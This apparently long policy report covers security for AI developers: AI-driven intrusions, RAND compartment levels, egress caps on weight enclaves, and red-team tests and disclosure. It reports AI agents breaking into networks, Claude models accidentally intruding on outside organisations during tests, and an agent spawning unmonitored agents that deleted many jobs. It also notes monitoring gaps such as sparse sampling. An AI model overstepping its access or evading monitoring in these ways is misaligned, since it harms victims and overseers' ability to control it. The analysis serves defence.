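Some delays also depend on the victim. An agent waiting for an administrator to log in to a shared server, as CISA's team did at the federal agency, can't make the administrator log in sooner. But waiting with an agent takes less of a human operator's time, so one operator could wait in a hundred networks at once.

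Repeated attempts help an attacker most when success depends on luck. A model that completes an attack 3 times in 10 has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. When a boundary is beyond a model's ability, the attacker needs a better model. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so more attempts probably wouldn't have helped Sol and were unnecessary for Astra.

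In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Task length doesn't measure how quickly a model crosses network boundaries, but a boundary that holds in a test this year may not hold against next year's model, so defenders have to repeat the test.

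Making many attempts helps an attacker less when defenders respond quickly and the network has several boundaries to cross. The water utility in CISA's 2026 test took 20 minutes to isolate the workstation it was slowest to catch. If it responded that quickly everywhere, an agent that needs 15 hours per boundary would have a 2.2% chance of crossing one. A hundred independent attempts, at $168 each or $16,800 in total, would have an 89% chance of producing at least one crossing, but only about a 0.1% chance that any attempt crossed three boundaries.

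Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the utility was not that fast between its outer machines and its bastion host. The defenders would also learn from the first few failures. But RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on another model's earlier progress, which saved it time and money. Defenders who remove only part of an intrusion could give the next agent a head start.

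### Can AI shorten detection as well?

Researchers have measured completion rates, hours and costs for AI attacks, mostly in networks without defenders. They have no comparable figures for how much AI reduces the time defenders need to detect and evict an intruder.

There are reasons to expect some reduction. Defenders at CISA's Organisation A missed real alerts among thousands of false ones, and software that can read every alert should help with that. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can let defenders detect and respond to attacks at machine speed, but says this will not happen automatically. This is a forecast, not a measured result.

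SecurityBrief reports that in a benchmark from the security company Simbian, current frontier models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian sells AI-led security, so it has some reason to show that a model alone isn't enough. Models may still be useful as assistants to human analysts, a less demanding role.

AISI had more success using models to look for weaknesses before an attack. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Fixing such problems removes routes an intruder could use, so it lengthens the time needed to cross the network rather than shortening the time needed to detect an intruder. Searching with models also works better for a defender who can give them full access to the network's settings, which an intruder has to discover piece by piece.

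In the GTG-1002 case, the AI provider detected the attack from activity on its own service. Because this monitoring happens outside the victim's network, an intruder can't switch it off by taking over a router. It works only when attackers use a model hosted by a company that monitors usage, so a group running its own copy of a model would avoid it.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and used Claude extensively to analyse the data. It doesn't compare those ten days with how long human analysts would have taken. Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its lasting access to other teams.

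## Compartments designed for AI developers

Several groups have designed compartments for AI developers. Their designs split research insights among many small compartments, so that no single theft takes them all, and keep model weights behind a boundary that lets data out only very slowly.

### Many small losses instead of one large one

Suppose 600 people at a laboratory can read all of its research, and each has a one-in-500 chance per year of giving an intruder access, perhaps by opening the wrong attachment or accepting a bribe. There is a 70% chance that at least one of them does so within a year, and the intruder then has everything. If the laboratory divides its research and staff into ten equal compartments, an intruder is just as likely to get in somewhere, but has only an 11% chance of getting into any particular compartment, so the laboratory exposes on average 11% of its research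 in a year instead of 70%.

This assumes that nobody crosses between compartments, but a patient intruder still makes progress. If the laboratory never evicts anyone, the average share exposed rises to 45% after five years. Without compartments, a total loss within five years would be almost certain.

RAND makes the most detailed version of this case in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues argue that compartmentalisation is the central principle for protecting research know-how. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas can also be stated very briefly. Participants in the study said the attention mechanism underlying today's language models could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

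Algorithmic techniques are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can use stolen techniques in every later model, whereas a copied weights file provides only one model, though it can be run immediately.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, and the experts they consulted worried most about human spies and careless conversation. Their compartments therefore separate people and papers as well as machines.

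### From need-to-know to separate buildings

The RAND framework has five levels, each matched to a class of attacker from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Level | Attacker | What separates the research teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A custom of sharing only with those who need to know |
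| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists that software enforces |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

A patient state intruder falls at level 4 or 5. RAND says a laboratory at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" most attackers at the matching level, but it is less confident about level 5, where a laboratory "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

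Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different training data.

With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on her laptop. At level 1 the company has secure logins and encrypted messages, but she can still read the recipe in the training team's files, and so could anyone who stole any employee's login. At level 2 she asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. The recipe stays with the team, but only because people follow custom and use good judgement.

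At level 3 the compartments have codenames, ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At level 4 two people in ALPINE must approve the request, and the summary carries a marker that would identify Dr Chen's copy if it leaked. An intruder who controlled every server in SUMMIT still couldn't read ALPINE's files, because those files have their own keys.

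At level 5 the teams work in separate shielded facilities, and nobody may belong to both. Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can't see technical content. A security officer reviews the answer, which then travels to SUMMIT on removable media under a two-person rule. This last step needs care because all 17 spying toolsets that ESET studied used USB drives to cross air gaps. RAND's rules require staff to check the media before and after each transfer.

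### Ten compartments at ten times the price

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that at level 5 the adversary's cost "scales with the number of compartments" because no single break-in opens them all. This is true for an adversary who wants everything, but it is weaker protection than the boundaries in the crossing model gave. An intruder had to cross those boundaries one after another, so each one reduced the chance of success by a further factor, whereas research compartments can be attacked separately. Ten compartments make it about ten times as expensive to steal everything, but no more expensive to steal the contents of one, such as the training recipe in ALPINE.

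In RAND's classification of attackers, a level 4 operation costs up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of them a year. If each compartment took one such operation to breach, one of these states could steal the contents of all ten for up to $100 million, using less than a tenth of its yearly capacity.

The number of compartments matters more for detection. If an intruder runs one operation against each of ten compartments, and each operation has an independent 20% chance of discovery, all ten go unnoticed only 11% of the time. Discovering one would also alert the defenders of the other nine compartments.

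The scaling also requires that the compartments share nothing an intruder could take over. At level 3 a company's identity system enforces the access lists, so an intruder who controls that system could join every compartment. In 2022, CISA's red team similarly used one directory to get into several sites of a divided network. Level 4 addresses this with separate keys, separate key-management systems where feasible, and fewer shared databases.

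Some sharing between compartments is harder to remove. A research director has to know what several teams have found. An internal AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's work to another, and security staff at leading AI companies told RAND they worry about this. An AI agent that works on several projects at once connects their compartments in the same way.

### Twenty experts and eight interviews

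The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending in person and ten remotely, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could reduce the risk, and the researchers converted the combined answers into five-point scores.

Scores from 20 people are rough. If 14 of them call an attack feasible, the share in a larger group of similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The researchers also looked at past espionage cases, but they didn't test a laboratory built to any of the levels. "Can likely thwart" is therefore an informed opinion about designs, and it doesn't include an estimate of how long an intruder would take to cross between compartments.

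The experts agreed that compartments were essential for protecting insights and that insiders and human spies were among the main risks. They also agreed on what belonged in the two lowest levels, but disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against a state.

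Measures that would slow research were also highly controversial. Neither side disputed that strict security was needed or that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense for a particular organisation. RAND's list of participants by expertise includes only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work inside the compartments had little say in the argument.

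### An enclave with a slow exit

Weights are easier to isolate because they are one very large file. RAND's 2024 report set five security levels for them, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Starting at the second level, weights may not be kept on laptops. The fifth level now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. Its acknowledgments include Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, who described in 2016 how a missing network path frustrates an intruder.

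The design puts one compartment inside another. The outer compartment is an air-gapped network on which the laboratory develops, trains and uses its models. It can span several sites, with each connection between them encrypted by at least two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this is enough to protect long-distance connections against a state.

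That network contains weight enclaves, which hold the most capable models and the machines that need to read their weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Only software that the laboratory has tested and signed can run there. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

The enclave's main protection against theft is an egress limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if nobody notices the attempted theft. This is an advantage over the boundaries that Salt Typhoon captured, because an intruder can rewrite a router's rules remotely but can't speed up a link whose hardware is slow.

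### What leaves at one megabit per second

Each laboratory is to choose its own cap, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The table shows the effect of a 1 megabit per second cap, assuming 2 TB of weights and about four bytes per token of text.

| Material | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A training recipe | 50 kB | 0.4 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 16 seconds |
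| A billion tokens of a model's output | 4 GB | 9 hours |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 500 GB | 46 days |
| Full weights | 2 TB | 185 days |

With outbound traffic capped at 1 megabit per second, an intruder who stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, could copy about two-thirds of the weights, which probably wouldn't make a working model. One who stayed for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, could copy the whole file twice. That cap is too high unless the laboratory expects to catch intruders within about six months. At a sixth of that rate, copying the file would take about three years.

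In practice the theft would probably take longer, because the intruder must share the link with the laboratory's own traffic. An intruder who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need five years at the original rate.

Like an unmonitored boundary in the crossing model, the cap only postpones the loss, but the laboratory can choose how long the delay lasts. If a model is out of date after a year, a cap that delays the theft of its weights for two years protects it nearly as well as a perfect boundary would. This is the strongest case for saying that a compartment stops a theft rather than slowing it.

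An intruder could shorten the delay by shrinking the model before sending it out. Published methods can do this with some loss of quality, but only signed software should run inside the enclave, so the 46 days in the table assume that the intruder manages to run one of these methods there. If four enclaves hold the same model and the intruder is in all of them, the intruder could also finish in 46 days by sending a different quarter of the file from each. Dividing different secrets among compartments limits the loss, but putting the same secret in more compartments gives an intruder more routes for sending it out.

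The cap does almost nothing to protect insights. The weights file is 40 million times the size of the recipe, so a link slow enough to stretch theft of the recipe to 185 days would carry one bit every 40 seconds, too slow for anyone to do research through it.

The enclave also has to let some insights out. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models elsewhere in the network would carry out. Such a plan can be exactly what a rival laboratory wants. The air gap around the whole network, with its guards, vetting and shielding, would still protect the plan, but an intruder who found a way across that gap would need to move very little data.

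A model's outputs are also valuable because a rival can use them to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. The draft standard counts outputs among the assets to protect, but an intruder would need only hours to copy out a large collection of them.

### When the outputs are as big as the model

The cap works only if the data that must leave is much smaller than the model, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. The assumption is reasonable for a model that a laboratory uses internally for research, the case they mainly have in mind. At four bytes a token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people reading at 50 tokens a second.

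A public service with a million simultaneous users at the same speed would need 200 MB per second, and a thief with sole use of that link could take 2 TB in under three hours. A developer could keep its newest model behind a slow exit while the model is used only internally, but would have to protect it in some other way after release.

Training a single model across several sites has the same problem, because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a method called DiLoCo that greatly reduces this traffic by having groups of machines work separately and synchronise only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. But exchanging 2 TB once a day still takes an average of 185 megabits per second, and a link that fast would let a thief take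 the weights in a day.

The draft standard requires anything above the cap to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative alternative. A laboratory that did this would routinely move devices large enough to hold its weights, so the security of the weights would depend on how it guarded and encrypted the devices.

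### Designs for data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a narrower task, running trained models. The proposed building has strictly partitioned systems and data diodes, the one-way links that some air-gapped networks use. Mathematical proofs would verify the rules for communication between partitions. RAND believes that developers could build such a centre now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

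The same summary lists little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the design's limits. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A building where nobody changes the software is much easier to defend than a laboratory where researchers change it every day, so the design offers little guidance on protecting research in progress.

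*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is broader and much less strict. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It briefly mentions egress limits as an option for some high-security centres, and elsewhere describes gateways that move data in and out at high speed. Over a 100-gigabit link, 2 TB would leave in under three minutes.

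According to Guo and Tomlinson, zero trust keeps the model safe from theft even when an intruder has taken over one component. NSA and CISA promise less for zero trust, and whether Guo and Tomlinson are right depends on which component the intruder takes. The management zone handles identities for the whole centre and connects to small controllers built into the servers. These controllers work independently of the operating system and can change how a machine starts up. An intruder in that zone could work beneath many of the checks, much as BRICKSTORM's operators worked beneath their victims' servers.

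The draft is a first analysis of threats, and it leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to other projects. Public comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that AI data centres lack established standards. A developer could follow the whole draft and still have no boundary designed to hold back a state attacker for months.

### How far along the developers are

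For RAND's invented company, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label level 1 "current best practice", and at that level any employee who can log in can read any team's research. They also write that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels. These are impressions, since the study didn't survey laboratories, but together they suggest that developers are at best inconsistent in limiting insights to the staff who need them.

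The task force's timetable is the best clue to how well laboratories can protect weights today. Thiergart's May 2025 talk, *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who wanted US laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years. By the 2026 draft, the technical group alone had 100 people, and the target was that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The task force would not need this goal if laboratories could already withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state.

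The draft thanks the deputy security chief of Anthropic, the security chief of OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but notes that the people named do not necessarily endorse it. The acknowledgment is therefore evidence of interest, but not of a commitment by any of the three companies.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for running a model on hardware that protects the customer's data and the model and restricts what the machine's operators can access. These principles are not evidence of what Anthropic has deployed. One approach in the paper builds the protection into the AI chip, and another extends it from the server's main processor to the chip.

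That difference matters for the draft standard, which calls for the chip to protect itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of their protection, and vendors do not claim that commercial products withstand physical attack. But a foreign intelligence service can supply someone who has physical access to the machine.

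Much of the gap will take years to close, whatever a laboratory decides today. Chip designers need years to add security features, and shielding buildings and vetting staff are also slow. Both RAND and the task force think a private company may be unable to do some of the vetting without government help.

### What the compartments cost researchers

RAND expects levels 1 and 2 to disrupt researchers very little. At level 3, researchers can no longer use their own devices or removable media for research, and software restricts copying and screenshots. At level 4, they can work remotely only from a few approved offices, need permission for foreign travel, and must report relationships that could expose them to coercion. They also can no longer use coding assistants that send their work to an outside company.

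Level 5 bans remote work on insights, and staff may have to live on site. Only people with clearance from one country could access some insights, which would exclude foreign colleagues. Researchers could belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments, although much AI research combines ideas from several areas.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these costs but do not estimate how much they would slow research. They do estimate that algorithmic progress roughly triples effective computing power each year, so even a small slowdown can compound. If compartments made a laboratory's progress 20% slower, after one year it would have about 80% of the effective computing power it would otherwise have had, and after three years about half. This is probably too pessimistic, because some of that progress comes from published work that every laboratory can use.

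But a rival with standing access to an open laboratory gets nearly all of that laboratory's progress just by spying. A 20% slowdown could easily be worth it to a laboratory that cares mainly about staying ahead of a particular foreign state, but a laboratory competing with domestic companies that have not slowed down has a strong reason to refuse.

The weight enclaves would also slow research into models' inner workings, including some that aims to make models safer. Researchers need direct access to the weights for this work, but the draft standard bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so they would have to send every change through testing and signing. If approval took a day, someone who now tries ten ideas one after another in an afternoon would need two working weeks.

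A laboratory can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. This would spare most researchers the travel rules and separate buildings. But little more than managers' discretion would then keep an intruder in one team from the work of the others, and an intruder with months inside could go on collecting that work.

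## Tests and disclosures that would settle the question for an AI lab

No AI developer appears to have published a long test of its internal network boundaries by a red team with a state's resources. Until one does, both sides have to argue from break-ins at other kinds of organisation, and the published ones are a biased sample.

### What the published cases leave out

A company that loses its secrets often has to say so, while one whose boundaries held can keep quiet. Suppose victims publish half of the cases in which a state intruder reached the secrets, and one in 50 of the cases in which a boundary held. If boundaries hold in 90 of 100 intrusions, the public hears of five crossings and about two contained intrusions. But if boundaries held only 10% of the time, 11 intrusions would also produce about five published crossings. Outsiders don't know how many attempts there were, so they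 can't tell from the five crossings whether boundaries are strong or weak. They could tell from the two contained cases, which is why Singapore's account of its telecom operators is useful, although governments and companies also have reasons to exaggerate such successes.

Undetected intrusions bias the record the other way, because they hide failures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing its own records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The same article reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. A record built on victims' reports would therefore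 have missed at least two of the three break-ins.

These break-ins were accidental, and a spy who hides on purpose should be harder to notice. The break-ins came to light because the attacker's records were available, but no foreign intelligence service will hand over its records. A red team's logs are the closest substitute because they show every crossing between network segments, whether or not a defender saw it.

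Many known victims, such as the utility in Littleton, had weak segmentation to begin with, as did the federal agency that CISA tested. Even many more cases like these would be weak evidence about a laboratory that had built its compartments properly.

### A test that starts inside

To test internal boundaries, the developer should start by giving the testers an ordinary employee's account in one compartment. Someone will eventually open a malicious attachment, and months of phishing would use up time and money without testing any internal boundary. CISA used granted access at the water utility after the defenders had caught its team. Banks have a similar precedent in CBEST, the UK regulators' programme of simulated attacks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating highly privileged insiders to test controls within the network rather than at the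 perimeter.

The test should last at least 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, and preferably a year. The level 4 attacker described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose operations cost up to $10 million, is a reasonable guide for the budget. Nobody is likely to fund a test at level 5, where an operation can cost $1 billion, so even a very good result would not show whether segmentation could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

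The testing team should look for decoys, because any copies it made of real secrets would become a target. The developer could plant a dummy weights file of realistic size, put invented research notes in every compartment, and add new notes each week. The weights file would test whether the team can get something very large out of the network. The weekly notes would show how much an intruder with standing access can keep reading.

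For each boundary, the team and the defenders should record:

- the number of days until the team crossed it, or the number of days it held
- when the first alert fired, and when a person first acted on it
- the share of the dummy weights and of the invented notes that the team had reached by then

When the defenders find the team, they should record when they would have evicted it and then let it continue. The crossing model needs both the eviction time and how long the boundary can hold, and nobody would learn the latter if a fast defender ended every run early.

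Someone also has to check that the boundaries were on during the test. SC Media describes a test environment that its designers believed was isolated but that could reach the public internet, and argues that evaluators should record the exact configuration they ran. AISI's Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router that let the models skip part of the network. A firewall left off at a real lab is a finding about that lab's security, but it doesn't show how well firewalls work.

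### Boundaries on, boundaries off

If the team fails to reach the dummy weights, the boundaries may have stopped it, or the team may have been unskilled, or the laboratory's passwords may have been unusually strong. Finding out requires the same team to attack the same systems with the boundaries switched off.

The comparison needs a copy of the research network, because running it on the live one would be reckless. A developer may already have something close to such a copy. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built prototype environments showing how its main workflows would run under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much those practices would reduce productivity. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to put some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

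A human team that attacks the copy twice will already know the network the second time. The tester can choose the order at random, or use AI agents that begin each run with no memory of the last. Another weakness is that few people work in a copy, so it will have fewer of the forgotten passwords and open sessions that helped CISA's team at the federal agency.

This comparison needs few runs if the boundaries make a big difference. Suppose a team attacks three times with the boundaries on and three times with them off, and succeeds in all three runs with them off and none with them on. If the boundaries had no effect, the three successes would fall this way 5% of the time. With ten runs of each kind, ten successes with the boundaries off and five with them on would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time.

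The defenders should then evict the team by removing every foothold they have found and resetting every credential, and the team should try again from the same account it started with. If it reaches the inner compartments again within days, either the clean-up missed something or the team had learned enough to cross quickly. If the second attempt takes as long as the first, the reset has delayed the team as long as the original boundaries did.

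### Ten clean tests are not many

Showing that boundaries help is much easier than showing that they rarely fail. If an intruder has probability p of crossing during a test, the probability of no crossings in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the largest p for which that probability is at least 5%. After ten tests without a crossing, the limit is 26%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 tests without a crossing, or 93 tests if one ends in a crossing.

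Even 5% isn't negligible, since a state that made 20 independent attempts would get through at least once 64% of the time.

The length of each test matters as well as the number. Ten clean tests of 180 days total 1,800 days. If crossings happen at a constant rate, the average crossing time is then at least 600 days, at the same confidence. Even after ten clean tests, then, an intruder who stays 122 days could have an 18% chance of crossing, and one who stays 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, could have a 48% chance.

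At $10 million each, 59 tests would cost $590 million. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so the tests would use more than half of that minimum for one company. Five developers that pooled their results and each ran two tests a year would need about six years, and by then the networks and the attackers would have changed. AI agents could make the tests much cheaper, but their low-cost runs on Zero Energy lasted hours rather than months, and no defenders were watching.

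The tests also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. One team attacking the same network ten times will tend to try the same ideas, so ten failures may provide little more evidence than one. Using different teams or different networks would help, although using different networks changes the question slightly.

In the table, "bounds the loss" and "only delays" stand for the two views of what segmentation does to a patient intruder.

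| Result | View it supports | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The team reaches the dummy weights unnoticed in one test | Only delays | Conclusive against the claim that nobody can cross, weak on how often it happens |
| No crossing in 10 independent tests | Bounds the loss | Moderately, since the true rate could be 26% |
| No crossing in 59 independent tests | Bounds the loss | Strongly, for attackers no better than the testers |
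| The team is as quick and successful with the boundaries on as off | Neither, since the boundaries don't even delay | Strongly, after about ten runs of each kind |
| Crossings take ten times longer with the boundaries on, and nobody notices any of them | Only delays | Strongly |
| Defenders would have evicted the team before it crossed in nearly every test, including after the reset | Bounds the loss | Strongly, while the monitoring stays as good |
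| After a full reset, the team is back in the inner compartments within days | Only delays | Moderately, since a better clean-up might prevent it |
| Over a year the team reads everything in its first compartment and nothing elsewhere | Bounds the loss | Moderately from one test, strongly if other teams repeat it |
| Time runs out while the team is carrying out a workable plan | Only delays | Weakly |

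A laboratory could get opposite results for its two kinds of secret, because an egress limit might keep the dummy weights inside the network for the whole year while the team read every week's fake notes.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic has published more than most labs about its security, but the public evidence is still far from such a test. The appendix on weight security in its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including network segmentation, limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights. The appendix explains the purpose of each control but gives no test results. The stated scope of the protections excludes state attackers with novel attack methods and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. Anthropic therefore does not claim that its boundaries would stop a patient intelligence service.

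According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the August report kept the same limits and added that no leading AI developer currently meets that higher bar. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. With no other information, there is a 60% chance that segmentation is one of them.

The security tests that Anthropic describes do not cover network segmentation. A member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic said it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", but that test covered the filters that block help with biological weapons. An automated attacker and human bounty hunters tried the same eight questions against three generations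 of filter, and the automated attacker did at least as well as the humans in all 24 comparisons. This shows that a developer can publish a like-for-like comparison of attackers without revealing how the attacks worked.

Incident reports come closer to giving the times that matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took model weights. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, so in Schwartau's terms nearly all of the exposure was detection time.

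In another incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, the agent started other agents that also ran outside monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because of the deletion, and they might not have noticed an agent that only copied files.

Monitoring can miss most of the traffic it covers. One of Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models used tools. If an intruder's agent made 100 calls there, the monitor would have had only an 18% chance of examining at least one of them. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for threats. The records should speed up detection and would let a red team's referee check the team's logs against them, but an intruder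 would also badly want access to them.

### Evaluators and the law

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started and would publish its risk assessments. A test of internal boundaries needs to start from almost exactly the access these evaluators have.

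METR specializes in AI models, not in breaking into networks, so a separate red team would probably have to do the attacking. The method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, would suit this work. It calls for evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims and to report publicly. For example, they could test a lab's claim that an intruder in one compartment will not reach another within six months.

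Tom's Guide points out that these arrangements are voluntary, that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He is right about a general audit, but a few people are enough to referee a single well-designed test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

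Every evaluator's account gives an intruder another way in. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to map the risks of different kinds of outside access. An embedded evaluator with access to several compartments would connect them, much as a research director does.

The law now requires some disclosure, but little that would show whether segmentation stops a patient intruder. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These compliance audits check whether a company follows its rules, but a company can follow every rule and still have a network that an intruder can get through. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks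 signatories for a "high-level description" of their safety measures (METR, 2025), which would not show whether those measures work.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The EU code is broader and covers serious security breaches, including stolen weights. Incident reporting alone would still reproduce the bias of the existing record, because nobody can report an intruder who went unnoticed and neither set of rules requires reports of boundaries that held.

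### How banks share their results

CBEST has solved part of this problem. Regulators have testers imitate real attackers, often states, against the live systems of important financial firms, and then publish the lessons without naming anyone. According to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*, only participating firms used to see the results.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 tests, in which the attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. They exploited poor segmentation, among other weaknesses, including a lack of separation between the systems where firms develop software and those where they run it. The regulators don't say how many of the 13 firms had this weakness, how long any boundary kept the attackers out, or how soon anyone noticed them. They advise firms to segment networks, among other measures, to "slow or prevent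 lateral movement", which doesn't settle whether segmentation stops a patient intruder or only slows one.

The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out similar tests for financial firms in the EU, with an attack phase of at least twelve weeks. Twelve weeks is short for testing segmentation against a patient intruder. In the earlier example of three unmonitored boundaries that take 60 days each to cross on average, an intruder has a 17% chance of crossing all three in twelve weeks and a 94% chance in a year. In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, a critic of CBEST similarly complains that its tests are "limited point in time assessments".

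An AI version could keep the anonymity and add the times for each boundary. It would also need longer tests and a body to collect the results. The UK's AISI is one candidate, because it has already worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on Zero Energy.

### Would publishing help the attackers?

Disclosing these results could help an attacker. If a laboratory admitted that it takes 200 days to notice an intruder and listed the boundaries that failed, a foreign intelligence service would know how long it has and where to start. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for redacting its security plans.

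The developer can publish the numbers that would settle the argument without describing a route through its network. A report of "three boundaries, no crossings in 1,800 days, median time to detection nine days" would not help an intruder cross the next boundary, and might deter some from trying. The developer can also withhold a bad result until it has fixed the flaw, as software companies routinely do with vulnerabilities.

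Because there are so few AI developers, aggregation works less well for them than for banks. If only two took part, each could work out the other's result from the average. The scheme would have to pool several years of tests or include companies that run large models without developing them, which would make the average less relevant to any one lab.

Confidential reporting avoids this. An evaluator sees everything but publishes only the number and length of the tests and whether they support the developer's claim. METR did something similar for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when it read non-public material from Anthropic and then said publicly that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. That review was about AI doing research, not about security, but it shows that a reviewer bound by confidentiality can still disagree in public.

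A confidential verdict would be enough for a government or a board deciding whether to trust one laboratory's compartments. It would do less to settle the public argument unless laboratories also announced each test before it began. If ten laboratories each ran one test, an intruder crossed between compartments in five of them, and only the laboratories with clean results published, readers would see five tests and no crossings.
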